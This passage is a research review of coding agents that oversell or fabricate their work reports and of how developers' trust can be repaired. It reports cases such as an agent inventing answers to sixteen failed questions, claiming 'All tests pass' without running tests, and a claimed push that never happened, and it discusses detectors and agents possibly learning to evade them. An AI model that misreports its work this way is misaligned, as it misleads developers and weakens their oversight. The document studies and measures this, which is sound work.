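*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the AI research lab Transluce, used a stricter threshold and found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. A language model judged whether the agent in each session had "oversold" its work, and how badly. Overselling counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a result from nothing, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rate was 0.1%.

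In one of the severe cases in the logs, the user had started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply all sixteen times. Each time, the agent made up a specific answer. It wrote these answers into a file of decisions that later agents would treat as settled, then presented a summary to the user. When the user wrote back, confused about where the answers had come from, the agent replied, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself," and added that the file was invalid.

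More than a third of reports (37%) may contain something untrue, while only about one session in fifty (1.8%) contains something as serious as the invented decisions. Developers who assume that all the false reports are that serious will trust their agents too little, and those who stop checking completion claims because of the 1.8% figure will trust them too much.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich produced a third figure but decline to use it. Their model judge marked 35.3% of all claims in agents' reports as unsupported, but when they checked 99 claims by hand, the judge agreed with the human coder only 56% of the time. The judge was also far more lenient, accepting 67% of those claims while the human accepted 36%. The 35.3% resembles Yang and colleagues' figure only by coincidence, because theirs is a share of reports rather than claims.

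In that hand check, one agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only run text searches through the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hesitate to call these fabrications because the agents may have believed what they reported. The first still clearly fits the definition of fabrication used here.

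### The cost of putting a false report right

Yang and colleagues then examined what happened after the false report in 286 of the admitted cases. They counted only activity that dealt with the disputed claim, such as checking it, correcting the report, finishing omitted work or testing a repair, and excluded new requests.

| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
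| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Responses by the main model | 36.67 | 22 | 85.80 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.80 |
| Recorded time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The typical case was fairly short, at three messages and under six minutes, but a minority of long ones pulled up the averages. Yang and colleagues counted only the time when the model was responding or a tool was running. They excluded the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, when a developer reads the answer, restarts the server and works out what to say. How much time developers spent is therefore unknown, and it could easily exceed the recorded 12.71 minutes.

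However, the false report did not cause all of this effort. If the agent had admitted that the dropdown was only half finished, someone would still have had to finish it. To isolate the effect of the false report, a researcher would need to compare these cases with similar ones in which the agent reported the same shortfall accurately, and Yang and colleagues have no such group. The false report does add the time the developer spends discovering the problem and any work she builds on the wrong assumption in the meantime.

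Fixing the error often took more than correcting a sentence. In the to-do case, the wrong number was already in the project's records, so the agent's correction had to go into a pull request, and the user then had to download the updated version. In another case, the agent had to find out why its finished work had never reached the pull request the user was looking at.

Users were also less happy. Yang and colleagues had a language model label the emotion in 849 user messages from these cases and 849 from other SWE-chat sessions, and reviewed the labels themselves. The model labelled 40.28% of the messages in the study cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of the others. Some difference is inevitable because every study case includes an objection, but the figure was still 30.71% without the first objections. Under 1% of messages in either group were abusive, and about half of the messages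 in the study cases were neutral.

So many users were still annoyed after an admission. The false report may not be the only reason, though. Yang and colleagues took the comparison messages from sessions they had not matched for how well the work was going, and people get annoyed at broken software even when everyone has been honest about it.

Dissatisfaction is also a poor measure of trust. In one case, an agent reported pushing a fix for a build that failed on Windows. After several more attempts, the user wrote that it was "still failing in CI" (the project's automated checks) and offered to move the session to a Windows machine so the agent could investigate there. The model labelled this message as dissatisfied, even though the user was offering the agent more access and more work. Another developer might write "ok, thanks" and stop believing the agent's reports about Windows, but the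 chat log would record only what that developer did and wrote.

Many of the irritated messages were useful to the agent. One user rebuilt the program, tried it with a new checkpoint (a saved state), and reported that "it was broken still", so the agent knew exactly what to test next. An agent that responded mainly by soothing the user would miss the most valuable part of such a message.

### False reports among other failures

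Tang and colleagues studied a wider range of problems between developers and agents. They combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, giving 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to search the sessions for episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. A second pass removed nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

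Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes, making it the third most common problem after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In a typical example, a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten items were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database lacked the necessary column. This was worse than an ordinary premature "done" because the developer had specifically asked for verification.

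False reports also grew as a share of all misalignment between February 2025 and April 2026. Misalignment as a whole became rarer per user turn over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. A change in the data may also partly explain the growth. False reports were more common in command-line sessions (26.66% of episodes), which came mostly from the later months, than in code editors (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The safest reading is that agents have improved faster at writing code than at reporting on it. Tang and colleagues, too, suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion.

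Their figures on how episodes end cover every kind of misalignment. A resolution was visible in only 9.33% of episodes, but others may also have been resolved, because developers tend to speak up when something fails and move on without comment when it works. Of the 1,504 visible resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, 5.52% came from the developer taking over, and 2.99% came from the agent correcting itself.

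Those percentages support the conclusion that once a problem is visible to the developer, she usually has to ask for the correction. They are weaker evidence that agents almost never admit false claims unprompted, because Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had objected. If an agent corrected its own false claim before anyone complained, the exchange would normally not have entered the data.

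Misalignment in one session also predicted misalignment in the next session in the same repository, which had a 51.9% chance of containing some, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. Each type of problem, including inaccurate self-reporting, was more likely than chance to recur in the next session. Some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more, so this need not mean that an agent carries a bad habit between sessions. Either way, a developer who has just caught a false report has a reason to read the next few more carefully, whatever the agent promised.

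### What developers never get to challenge

A developer can object only to what she knows about, and she learns very little from a work report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report refers to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. About a third of the claims concerned outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". These claims matter most to the developer and are the hardest to confirm from a list of actions.

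Agents often announce a plan before they start, and on average they abandoned 27.7% of the steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether an agent's final report was closer to its plan or to the log, after reducing all three to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. The report tended to follow the log when the agent had kept to its plan, but the further the agent had strayed, the more its report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55).

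This hints that some false reports arise because the agent describes what it set out to do instead of what it did. The evidence is limited, because the comparison used six action types and very short reports, and it tested the order of the actions rather than the truth of the claims. Still, if an agent has said "I'll update the handler, then run the tests" and later has trouble with the handler, the developer should look for the test run in the log before she believes a report that mentions one.

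Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how much a reader could learn from coding agents' reports. They had agents work on 37 real software issues and generated 4,799 questions about what had happened, including failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks. A model answered 52.0% correctly when given only the agent's reports, 73.6% when given everything shown on the terminal, and 92.7% when given the complete record. The gap between the reports and the complete record was still 34.8 percentage points at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix worked.

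Some of the missing facts were important. In one task, the agent noticed that with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could later cause a server error on another device. The developer could not have learned this from the agent's progress reports. Xu and colleagues also had two models pick the questions a supervisor would need answered. The gap was 36.1 points on the questions both models picked.

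More often than not, the report mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail to answer the question. Adding the evidence to a thin report helped, but adding only a mention of the event made no measurable difference. A correction that says only "I should have mentioned that some tests failed" would presumably help just as little.

Most encouragingly, when Xu and colleagues put the same questions directly to the agent that had done the work, it answered 93.6% correctly. The agent could retrieve the information but had left it out of its report. This fits Yang and colleagues' cases, where an agent often finds its error soon after someone asks. A developer can therefore learn a good deal by asking "which tests did you run, and on which version?" before she has any reason for suspicion. However, Xu and colleagues asked neutral questions about facts in the record, and an agent may do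 worse when the honest answer is that it did not do what it claimed.

### Checking reports before anyone complains

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims without relying on users to notice them. The tool receives a work report and the transcript up to that point, picks out the claims it can check, and compares each with the records. Its instructions draw on the four categories, so it checks, for example, whether a test covered the behaviour the agent described. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence.

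For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The last two rows are more informative for a developer. FaithDetector missed about one in eight unfaithful claims, while the simple request missed two in five. About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false.

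In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this mistake, which the simple request missed. But FaithDetector could also be too strict. It flagged a claim that installing some packages had created a certain file because the agent had not checked that the file existed, even though the install command normally creates it.

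The tool's scores may be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues devised the categories, wrote the detector's instructions around them and annotated the reports used to score it, so the detector and the annotations may miss the same problems. The simple request was also very short, and a longer prompt without the categories might have closed part of the gap. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether developers make better decisions with the tool. They also warn that agents trained to satisfy an imperfect detector might learn to evade it.

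Even so, if software can catch most false claims before the developer reads them, the agent can correct the report while it is still a draft, and there is no breach of trust to repair. The developer would then rely on the detector as well as the agent, and would need to know that the detector misses one in eight false claims.

### Losses that leave no complaint

All the research on challenged reports depends on someone noticing the error and saying so. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) calls a failure invisible if the user does not catch it or does not react. The user may even thank the AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) uses the same distinction and finds that 85.6% of failures are invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones. If developers are similar, records of pushback mostly describe experts and rarely include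 novices who accept a fabricated test report.

Developers who notice an error and keep quiet are missing from the data too. Tang and colleagues excluded cases in which a developer silently rejected the agent's work or fixed the code by hand, because the chat contains no evidence of them. SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because it includes a session only if the developer commits code from it. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could lower their ratings of session success, which average 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

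These are the sessions in which one would most expect trust to collapse. Yang and colleagues' follow-up includes only users who stayed to argue, and they probably have more trust left, or fewer alternatives, than those who leave. The dataset also leans towards early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Company developers working on private code with a tool their employer chose might complain less and check more, or the reverse.

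Agents that deny a false report are also absent, in this case because Yang and colleagues required an admission. Their cases therefore can't show what happens when an agent insists that the tests passed, blames the developer's machine or changes the subject. Some of the 1,221 annotations they started from presumably involved such responses. When an agent denies an error, the developer has to prove the error as well as find it, and the 4.29 turns and 12.71 minutes don't include that work.

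## Whether a fabrication is read as incompetence or dishonesty

When a developer discovers that the agent never ran the tests behind "all 212 tests pass", she has to decide what kind of failure it was. Perhaps the agent is bad at running tests, which is a problem of ability in the 1995 trust model, and she should check its test results. Or perhaps it reports checks whether or not it made them, which the model would class as a problem of integrity. That gives her a reason to doubt everything else it has told her, including the parts that were true. Experiments on people suggest that trust recovers much less easily from a breach of integrity than from a failure of ability.

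### Why one dishonest act counts for so much

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, explain the difference with a theory that the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed in 1979. A competent person can perform badly because of low effort or difficult circumstances, but an incompetent person cannot perform well, so people treat one success as good evidence of competence and one failure as only weak evidence against it. With honesty, people give more weight to the failure. They assume that an honest person won't cheat in any situation, but that a dishonest person will behave honestly when it benefits them or when someone is watching, so they treat one dishonest act as close to conclusive and one honest act as weak evidence. In Kim and colleagues' example, a single home run makes someone a home run hitter despite later strikeouts, and a single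 theft makes someone an embezzler even if they never steal again.

This reasoning is sound only if honest people almost never commit the act. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one colleague in ten is dishonest, and that dishonest colleagues falsely say "I checked" half the time, while honest ones do so one time in a hundred. A single false "I checked" then raises the probability that a colleague is dishonest from 10% to 85%. If honest colleagues made the same false claim one time in ten, perhaps out of haste, the probability would rise only to 36%.

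### The accountant who misfiled a tax return

Kim and colleagues tested how this affects trust repair. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant, and showed them a video of a job interview. In the video, the recruiter told the applicant she had been accused of understating a client's capital gains in her last job. In some versions she was said to have done it because she didn't know the tax code, and in others to have done it on purpose. The applicant then either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the allegation and blamed office politics.

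A second experiment, with 444 students, added an official ruling on whether she was guilty. The table shows the students' mean ratings on seven-point scales. The "guilt unknown" columns come from the first experiment, and the "guilt confirmed" columns come from the guilty rulings in the second.

| Allegation and response | Her integrity, guilt unknown | Her integrity, guilt confirmed | Willingness to hire, guilt unknown | Willingness to hire, guilt confirmed |
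|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance, denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

When people did not know whether an applicant was guilty, an apology helped her if she was accused of ignorance but badly hurt her if she was accused of cheating, because it confirmed the allegation. The damage was to her perceived honesty rather than her perceived competence. In the first experiment, students rated the competence of the applicant who confessed to cheating at 5.74, compared with 4.56 for the one who confessed to ignorance.

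The paper is best known for concluding that people regain more trust by apologising for incompetence and denying dishonesty. That would be poor advice for a coding agent even if it were ethical, because the developer can usually confirm the agent's guilt from the transcript. Once the students knew that the applicant had cheated, her denial no longer protected her reputation for integrity, and it made them much less willing to hire her. They were almost as willing to hire someone who had admitted cheating as someone who had admitted ignorance. Kim and colleagues put more weight on the other measures. A false denial of cheating did the applicant very little harm on most of those, and they worry that this rewards liars.

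The row for ignorance and denial may matter most for coding agents. An applicant who had only made a mistake, but falsely denied it, was rated as low on integrity as the one who had cheated. Similarly, an agent that misreads a test log and then insists it read the log correctly could turn a failure of ability into a breach of integrity.

An alleged failure of ability still counted against the applicant. In a pilot study with 71 other students, the allegation of ignorance alone cut her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68. The students seem to have been willing to revise that judgement upwards once she apologised. They were also judging a stranger who had done them no harm, which probably made forgiveness easier.

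*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2005) found that declining to comment worked about as well as denial after a breach of competence, where apology worked better, and about as well as apology after a breach of integrity, where denial worked better.

Kim, Dirks and colleagues (2006), in *When More Blame is Better than Less*, used the accountant again in an experiment with 189 students. This time she always apologised, but either took the blame or blamed outside causes. Taking the blame restored more trust after an allegation of ignorance, while blaming outside causes restored more after an allegation of cheating. According to the paper, guilt of a dishonest act is so damaging that even an excuse people doubt is better than none.

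A coding agent often has such an excuse, and it may be true. In the Transluce case of the invented planning decisions, the agent's tool for asking the user questions really was broken. That explains why the agent had no answers, but not why it made some up.

Later studies of organisations complicate these findings. Fuoli et al. found that a company accused of corruption did better to deny it than to apologise, despite strong evidence of guilt. This is hard to reconcile with the hiring figures above. In *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 participants, people found an apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal, which helped to repair trust, but the apology also did damage that the alternatives did not. The evidence that breaches of integrity are harder to repair is stronger than the evidence for any rule about what to say afterwards.

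### Losing money with and without a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, separated the harm of being let down from the harm of being deceived. Their 262 participants played seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If passed, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The experimenters had invented the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every round after that.

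Everyone therefore saw the same selfish behavior followed by the same fair behavior. But before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a handwritten note in which the partner promised to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent an apology, a promise to return $9 every time, both, or nothing.

The false notes raised the probability that participants would pass their money in the second round by 35 percentage points. But among participants who received no apology or promise, those who had been given the false notes were 36 points less likely to pass their money in the sixth round, after three rounds of fair treatment. Participants who had seen only the selfish conduct largely recovered their trust.

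A seven-round game is too short to support Schweitzer and colleagues' conclusion that trust damaged by deception "never fully recovers". They estimated the long-term gap, 37 points, by extending a fitted curve beyond the rounds people played. The design favoured recovery in one respect, because participants learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their own money. A developer who stops using an agent doesn't see the accurate reports it would have written.

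Deception also made a later promise from the partner less effective. Without the false notes, a promise raised the probability that participants would pass money in the third round by 58 percentage points. After false notes, the increase was 51 points smaller, so the promise had almost no effect until the partner's actions had backed it up. In a final questionnaire, participants who had received a promise rated the partner's trustworthiness at 4.77 out of 7 without false notes and 2.65 with them. The apology had no significant effect in either group. It expressed regret for taking so much money but did not mention the notes, and Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that an apology for the deception itself might have worked better.

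The design is fairly close to the developer's situation. An agent that delivers broken code and says it is broken is like the partner who keeps the money. If the agent instead reports "all tests pass", it is like the partner who also sent the note. The comparison fails if the false report is not deception. Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, and few people would confidently say that a coding agent intends anything.

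### Is a fabricated "I checked" a breach of integrity?

The argument that it is has three premises:

1. "I checked" is a claim about the agent's own conduct.
2. The agent had the record that refutes it.
3. The developer relied on it.

If a colleague did all this, most people would call it dishonest. The usual objection to saying the same of a model is that it has no intent to deceive. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about robots in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*. They say robots are not driven by motives such as greed or deception and only reflect how their developers programmed them.

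People rarely make honest mistakes about what they did a minute ago. A developer may be misinformed about a software library, but she usually knows whether she has just run a command, so a false statement about it looks like a lie. That inference is weaker for a coding agent, which does not remember running a command in the way a person does. It has only the text in its context, and it may write "I ran the tests" because its plan included that step or because reports of finished work tend to contain that sentence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's finding that reports drift towards the original plan fits this account. If this account is right, the sentence is more like a bad guess than false testimony, though a developer can hardly avoid reading it as testimony.

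The second premise does the most to distinguish a false "I checked" from an ordinary hallucination. Xu and colleagues' questions to agents showed that an agent can usually use the record it has. An agent that fails to consult its record may be careless rather than deceitful, but between people, carelessness is only a partial defence. A mechanic who ticks every box on an inspection sheet out of habit may not mean to deceive anyone, but a customer who found out would not blame a lack of skill.

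An assistant sometimes has no evidence that its claim is false. If a subagent reported a test run that never happened, the main agent may have had nothing to contradict the report. In a very long session, the program may also have replaced the early part of the transcript with a summary that left out the relevant details. In those cases the false claim looks more like a failure of ability than dishonesty.

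The third premise, that the developer relied on the false claim, explains how the claim harmed her. It doesn't show whether the agent's ability or its integrity failed, because people rely on both in each other. If she had rerun the tests before merging, she would have lost only a few minutes and learned the same thing about the agent.

There is also an unstated premise that a breach of integrity does not require intent. The 1995 definition of integrity supports this, since an agent that reports checks it never made does not adhere to the principle of reporting only what one did, whatever happens inside the model. The experiments support it less well, because the cheating accountant in Kim and colleagues' experiment acted on purpose, and the partner in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment apparently did too.

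One reply to the objection is that intent matters less than how the developer classifies the act, because the trust at stake is hers. Kim and colleagues' results are good evidence for this, since the misfiled tax return was the same in every video and only the description of the accountant's reasons changed.

The reply works as a prediction of how developers will react, but it doesn't show that they would be right. Someone who decides that the agent "lies" may draw conclusions that don't follow, such as that it deliberately hides flaws, and may infer too much from one incident. All twelve models in Smyth and colleagues' tests sometimes claimed a full review that they had not done, so none of them is like an honest person who would never do this. They are more like the invented colleagues who make false claims out of haste, for whom a single incident is much weaker evidence. It is still some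 evidence, since Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting tends to recur in the next session.

The matching rule about ability, that success at a hard task implies competence at easier ones, is also unsafe for agents. A person who fixes a very hard bug can almost certainly run a test suite and report the result, but an agent that fixes the same bug may not do both reliably.

On balance, the developer should treat a fabricated "I checked" like a breach of integrity in one practical respect, by doubting the agent's other reports about its own work and not only its skill with tests. This doesn't justify attributing a bad character to the agent. If she wants to hold someone responsible, the company that trained and sold the agent is a better candidate, because it does have intentions and can keep or break a commitment to its customers.

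### How people judge machines that fail

Early research on automation mostly concerned failures of ability and suggested that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless the researchers had explained why it might err. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named a related finding "algorithm aversion". People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

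A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a machine's errors disappoint them more. Kox and colleagues review the later evidence and find it inconsistent. In some studies, trust did fall further after a failure by a more machine-like partner. In others, people started out trusting humans and machines equally, or overestimated the human instead.

Their review also describes a study in which people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability but less harshly for a breach of integrity or benevolence. Similarly, the physicist César Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from a series of experiments that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. If developers do the same, they may care a lot that the code is broken and little about whether the agent was "dishonest". This challenges the distinction more seriously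 than the philosophical objection about intent does, because it suggests that listeners may not classify machines' failures the way the reply assumes.

Other experiments suggest that they do, at least when a robot talks. In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a shooting game on tablets against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship. Echo then used the power-up and said either "Oh no! I hit the wrong button!" or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, Echo either apologised or denied using it.

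At their next opportunity, 45.0% of the participants who had heard the robot, Echo, gloat froze its ship, compared with 21.4% of those who had heard it blame the wrong button. Freezing the robot was usually the worse move, since the other power-up earned more points on average. Participants retaliated most, at 60%, when Echo combined gloating with denial. The difference between the gloating and wrong-button groups did not persist at the two later opportunities, so a robot's apparent bad faith may matter for a shorter time than a person's.

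Participants also tended to agree that Echo had lied to them, with an average rating of 5.56 out of 7. The average was 5.05 even among those who had heard Echo blame the wrong button and apologise. The more strongly people believed Echo had lied, the less they trusted it (a correlation of −0.56). Echo had made an explicit promise, which a coding agent's false report does not usually involve. Still, people appear to call a machine's false statement a lie without much evidence of intent.

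Kox and colleagues compared an error with a deliberate choice. In a computer simulation of a military patrol, 44 students followed a guide, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, until an explosive went off just ahead of them. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student completed one mission with each explanation and rated the guide three times per mission on a scale from 1 to 5.

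| Explanation and quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

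In Kox and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the guide's benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely when the failure was explained by a weak sensor. When it was explained by a deliberate choice, integrity ratings stayed about where they were after the explosion, and benevolence ratings fell further. The study found no difference between the human and the robot, but with 22 students in each group it could easily have missed a modest one. The guide was open about its choice, so the experiment shows how people react to a partner with the wrong priorities rather than to a dishonest one.

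A navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, summarised in *When Robots Say No*, is consistent with this. When a robot departed from a person's instructions, blaming an outside cause repaired trust best and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. But people may not separate machines' failures of competence and integrity as neatly as these experiments do. In a thesis based on 743 observations from an online experiment, Zhang (2021) divided a robot's technical failures into errors of logic, meaning and syntax. Participants did not distinguish competence from integrity quite as they would for a person, and theories of how people assign blame explained only part of their trust.

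These results give a coding agent a bad incentive. A developer learns far more about what to expect next time from "I skipped the tests because the suite takes ten minutes" than from "I misread the output", but the first explanation will probably reduce her trust more. If training rewards agents for keeping users satisfied, it could teach them to describe every fabrication as a mistake. Sebo and colleagues warn designers against this because a robot that presents a breach of integrity as a mistake misleads people about its capabilities and intentions. A developer can at least check the excuse against the transcript, where any output the agent misread has to appear.

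## Apologies, explanations and denials in experiments

Researchers distinguish several kinds of reply an agent can give when a developer points out that the tests never ran. An apology expresses regret ("I'm sorry I told you the tests passed"). An explanation gives a cause ("The test command never started, and I reported the result I expected"). A denial rejects the blame ("The tests did pass, so something must have changed on your machine"). A promise commits the agent to better conduct, which the developer can confirm only in later tasks. Real replies usually combine several of these.

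In theory, apologies, denials and explanations repair trust in different ways. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) describes an apology as a social ritual that works mainly on the emotions and restores the expectations that the offender broke. A denial blames something else for the failure, so that the failure no longer counts as evidence about the accused. An explanation helps with prediction, because a developer who knows why the agent misreported one test run can guess when it will misreport another.

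An explanation did the most for perceived integrity in an experiment described in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, though the reasoning above suggests it should mostly repair a machine's reputation for ability. Participants checked the work of a robot that read serial numbers, loaded boxes and, by design, picked a few wrong ones. The robot's explanation, "I see that was the wrong serial number", explains little, but it admits the error, and participants may have been rewarding the admission.

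### The parts of a human apology

Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, divided an apology between people into six parts:

- an expression of regret
- an explanation of what went wrong
- an acknowledgement of responsibility
- a declaration of repentance
- an offer of repair
- a request for forgiveness

People judged these parts of an apology singly and in combination, both as bare definitions and as replies to a breach of trust. The breach resembled the one in the accountant experiments, with a job applicant who had filed a tax return incorrectly, either knowingly or through incompetence. Apologies with more parts worked better.

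The Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements* lists the acknowledgement of responsibility, the explanation and the offer of repair as the most important parts of an apology. The request for forgiveness was the least effective, and Lewicki told ZME Science that it is the one to leave out if necessary. According to *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), each part had the same value whether the applicant had been incompetent or dishonest, although participants were less willing overall to accept an apology for dishonesty.

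This is fairly good news for coding agents. An agent's regret is doubtful at best, but the agent can give an accurate explanation and can often offer repair immediately by running the tests it claimed to have run. Lewicki also cautioned that the participants only read the apologies, and that eye contact and tone of voice may matter a great deal in person. This limitation hardly applies to an agent that communicates in text.

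David De Cremer and colleagues found in 2011 that people "do not react as positively toward an apology as they think they will", as quoted by the Association for Psychological Science. Experiments in which participants imagine receiving an apology may therefore exaggerate its benefits. This limitation applies to most of Lewicki and colleagues' work and to the most relevant study of chatbots.

### Three apologies for an invented citation

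*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested apologies for a confident fabrication. Its 162 participants saw conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot in an error. In one, she asked for a reference on mindfulness and productivity, and the chatbot supplied one with authors, journal and page numbers. Alice looked it up and found that it did not exist.

The other two conversations contained more familiar errors. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation because it ignored a difference in time zones. In the other, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

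After each error, participants saw two possible replies and chose the one they preferred. Ashktorab and colleagues based the three types of reply on the philosopher Nick Smith's account of apology. For the invented citation, the rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory apology added that the chatbot makes mistakes because it generates answers from patterns in its training data, without checking them in real time. The empathic apology began "I am so sorry" and acknowledged that inaccurate citations can cause frustration, wasted time and doubts about academic honesty. In every version, the chatbot then replaced the invented citation with the same real one, and Alice thanked it.

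Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every error, making nine choices in all. Ashktorab and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each apology a strength. The probability that apology A beats apology B is then

strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B).

Each error involved three comparisons, so a difference counted as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 ÷ 3, or about 0.017.

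| Error | Order of preference | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| All errors together | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall but had no clear favourite for the invented citation. The largest difference there, between the explanatory and rote apologies, had a p-value of 0.040, which would have been significant in a single test but did not meet the stricter threshold for multiple comparisons.

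Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no good precedent for this kind of fabrication. One participant called it "a bizarre and difficult mistake to make." A person who invents a source that anyone can look up might seem like a compulsive liar, but compulsive liars tend to deny everything when caught, whereas a chatbot apologises at once.

The wording of the apologies offers a simpler explanation. The chatbot named the specific cause of the reservation error, but for the citation it gave a cause that would apply to any wrong answer from any chatbot. It did not admit in any of the three replies that it had made the reference up, and in the empathic one it called such citations merely "inaccurate". *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier research on robots, which found that detailed and specific explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements.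 A reply such as "I wrote that reference without looking anything up, and the authors and page numbers are invented" might have easily outperformed the others, but nobody tested one like it.

Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, whether each error would make them angry, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust it to be right next time. They said they would trust it less after the invented citation than after the wrong reservation time (p = .0016). Biased advice also lowered trust compared with the wrong time, and did not differ significantly from the invented citation. A measure of how severe the error seemed, which combined the ratings for anger and stopping use, averaged 3.69 for the citation, 3.43 for the time and 3.27 for the biased advice. These differences were not significant.

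The fabrication affected what people expected of the chatbot more clearly than how annoyed they were. If the same holds for developers, one who replies calmly to a fabricated test report may no longer believe the agent. Of the comments on the citation, 17.53% expressed outright distrust, compared with 9.23% for the reservation. Another 20.10% of the citation comments made trust conditional on the chatbot's future performance. Because people rated the error itself, these ratings don't show whether any of the apologies helped.

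### Complaints about each type

About half of the participants who picked an explanatory apology (50.66%) said they appreciated the explanation. The most common reason for rejecting one was that it gave unnecessary information (18.59%), followed by the complaint that the chatbot was making excuses or shifting the blame (12.39%). In the bias case, the chatbot attributed its suggestion to stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as a justification. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that an explanation also acknowledge the harm and take clear responsibility for it.

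A further 6.76% of the reasons for rejecting an explanatory apology were that the explanation made the chatbot less credible. This reaction may be sensible, because someone who learns that a chatbot writes citations without checking them has good reason to trust its citations less, even if a designer would count this as a failed repair.

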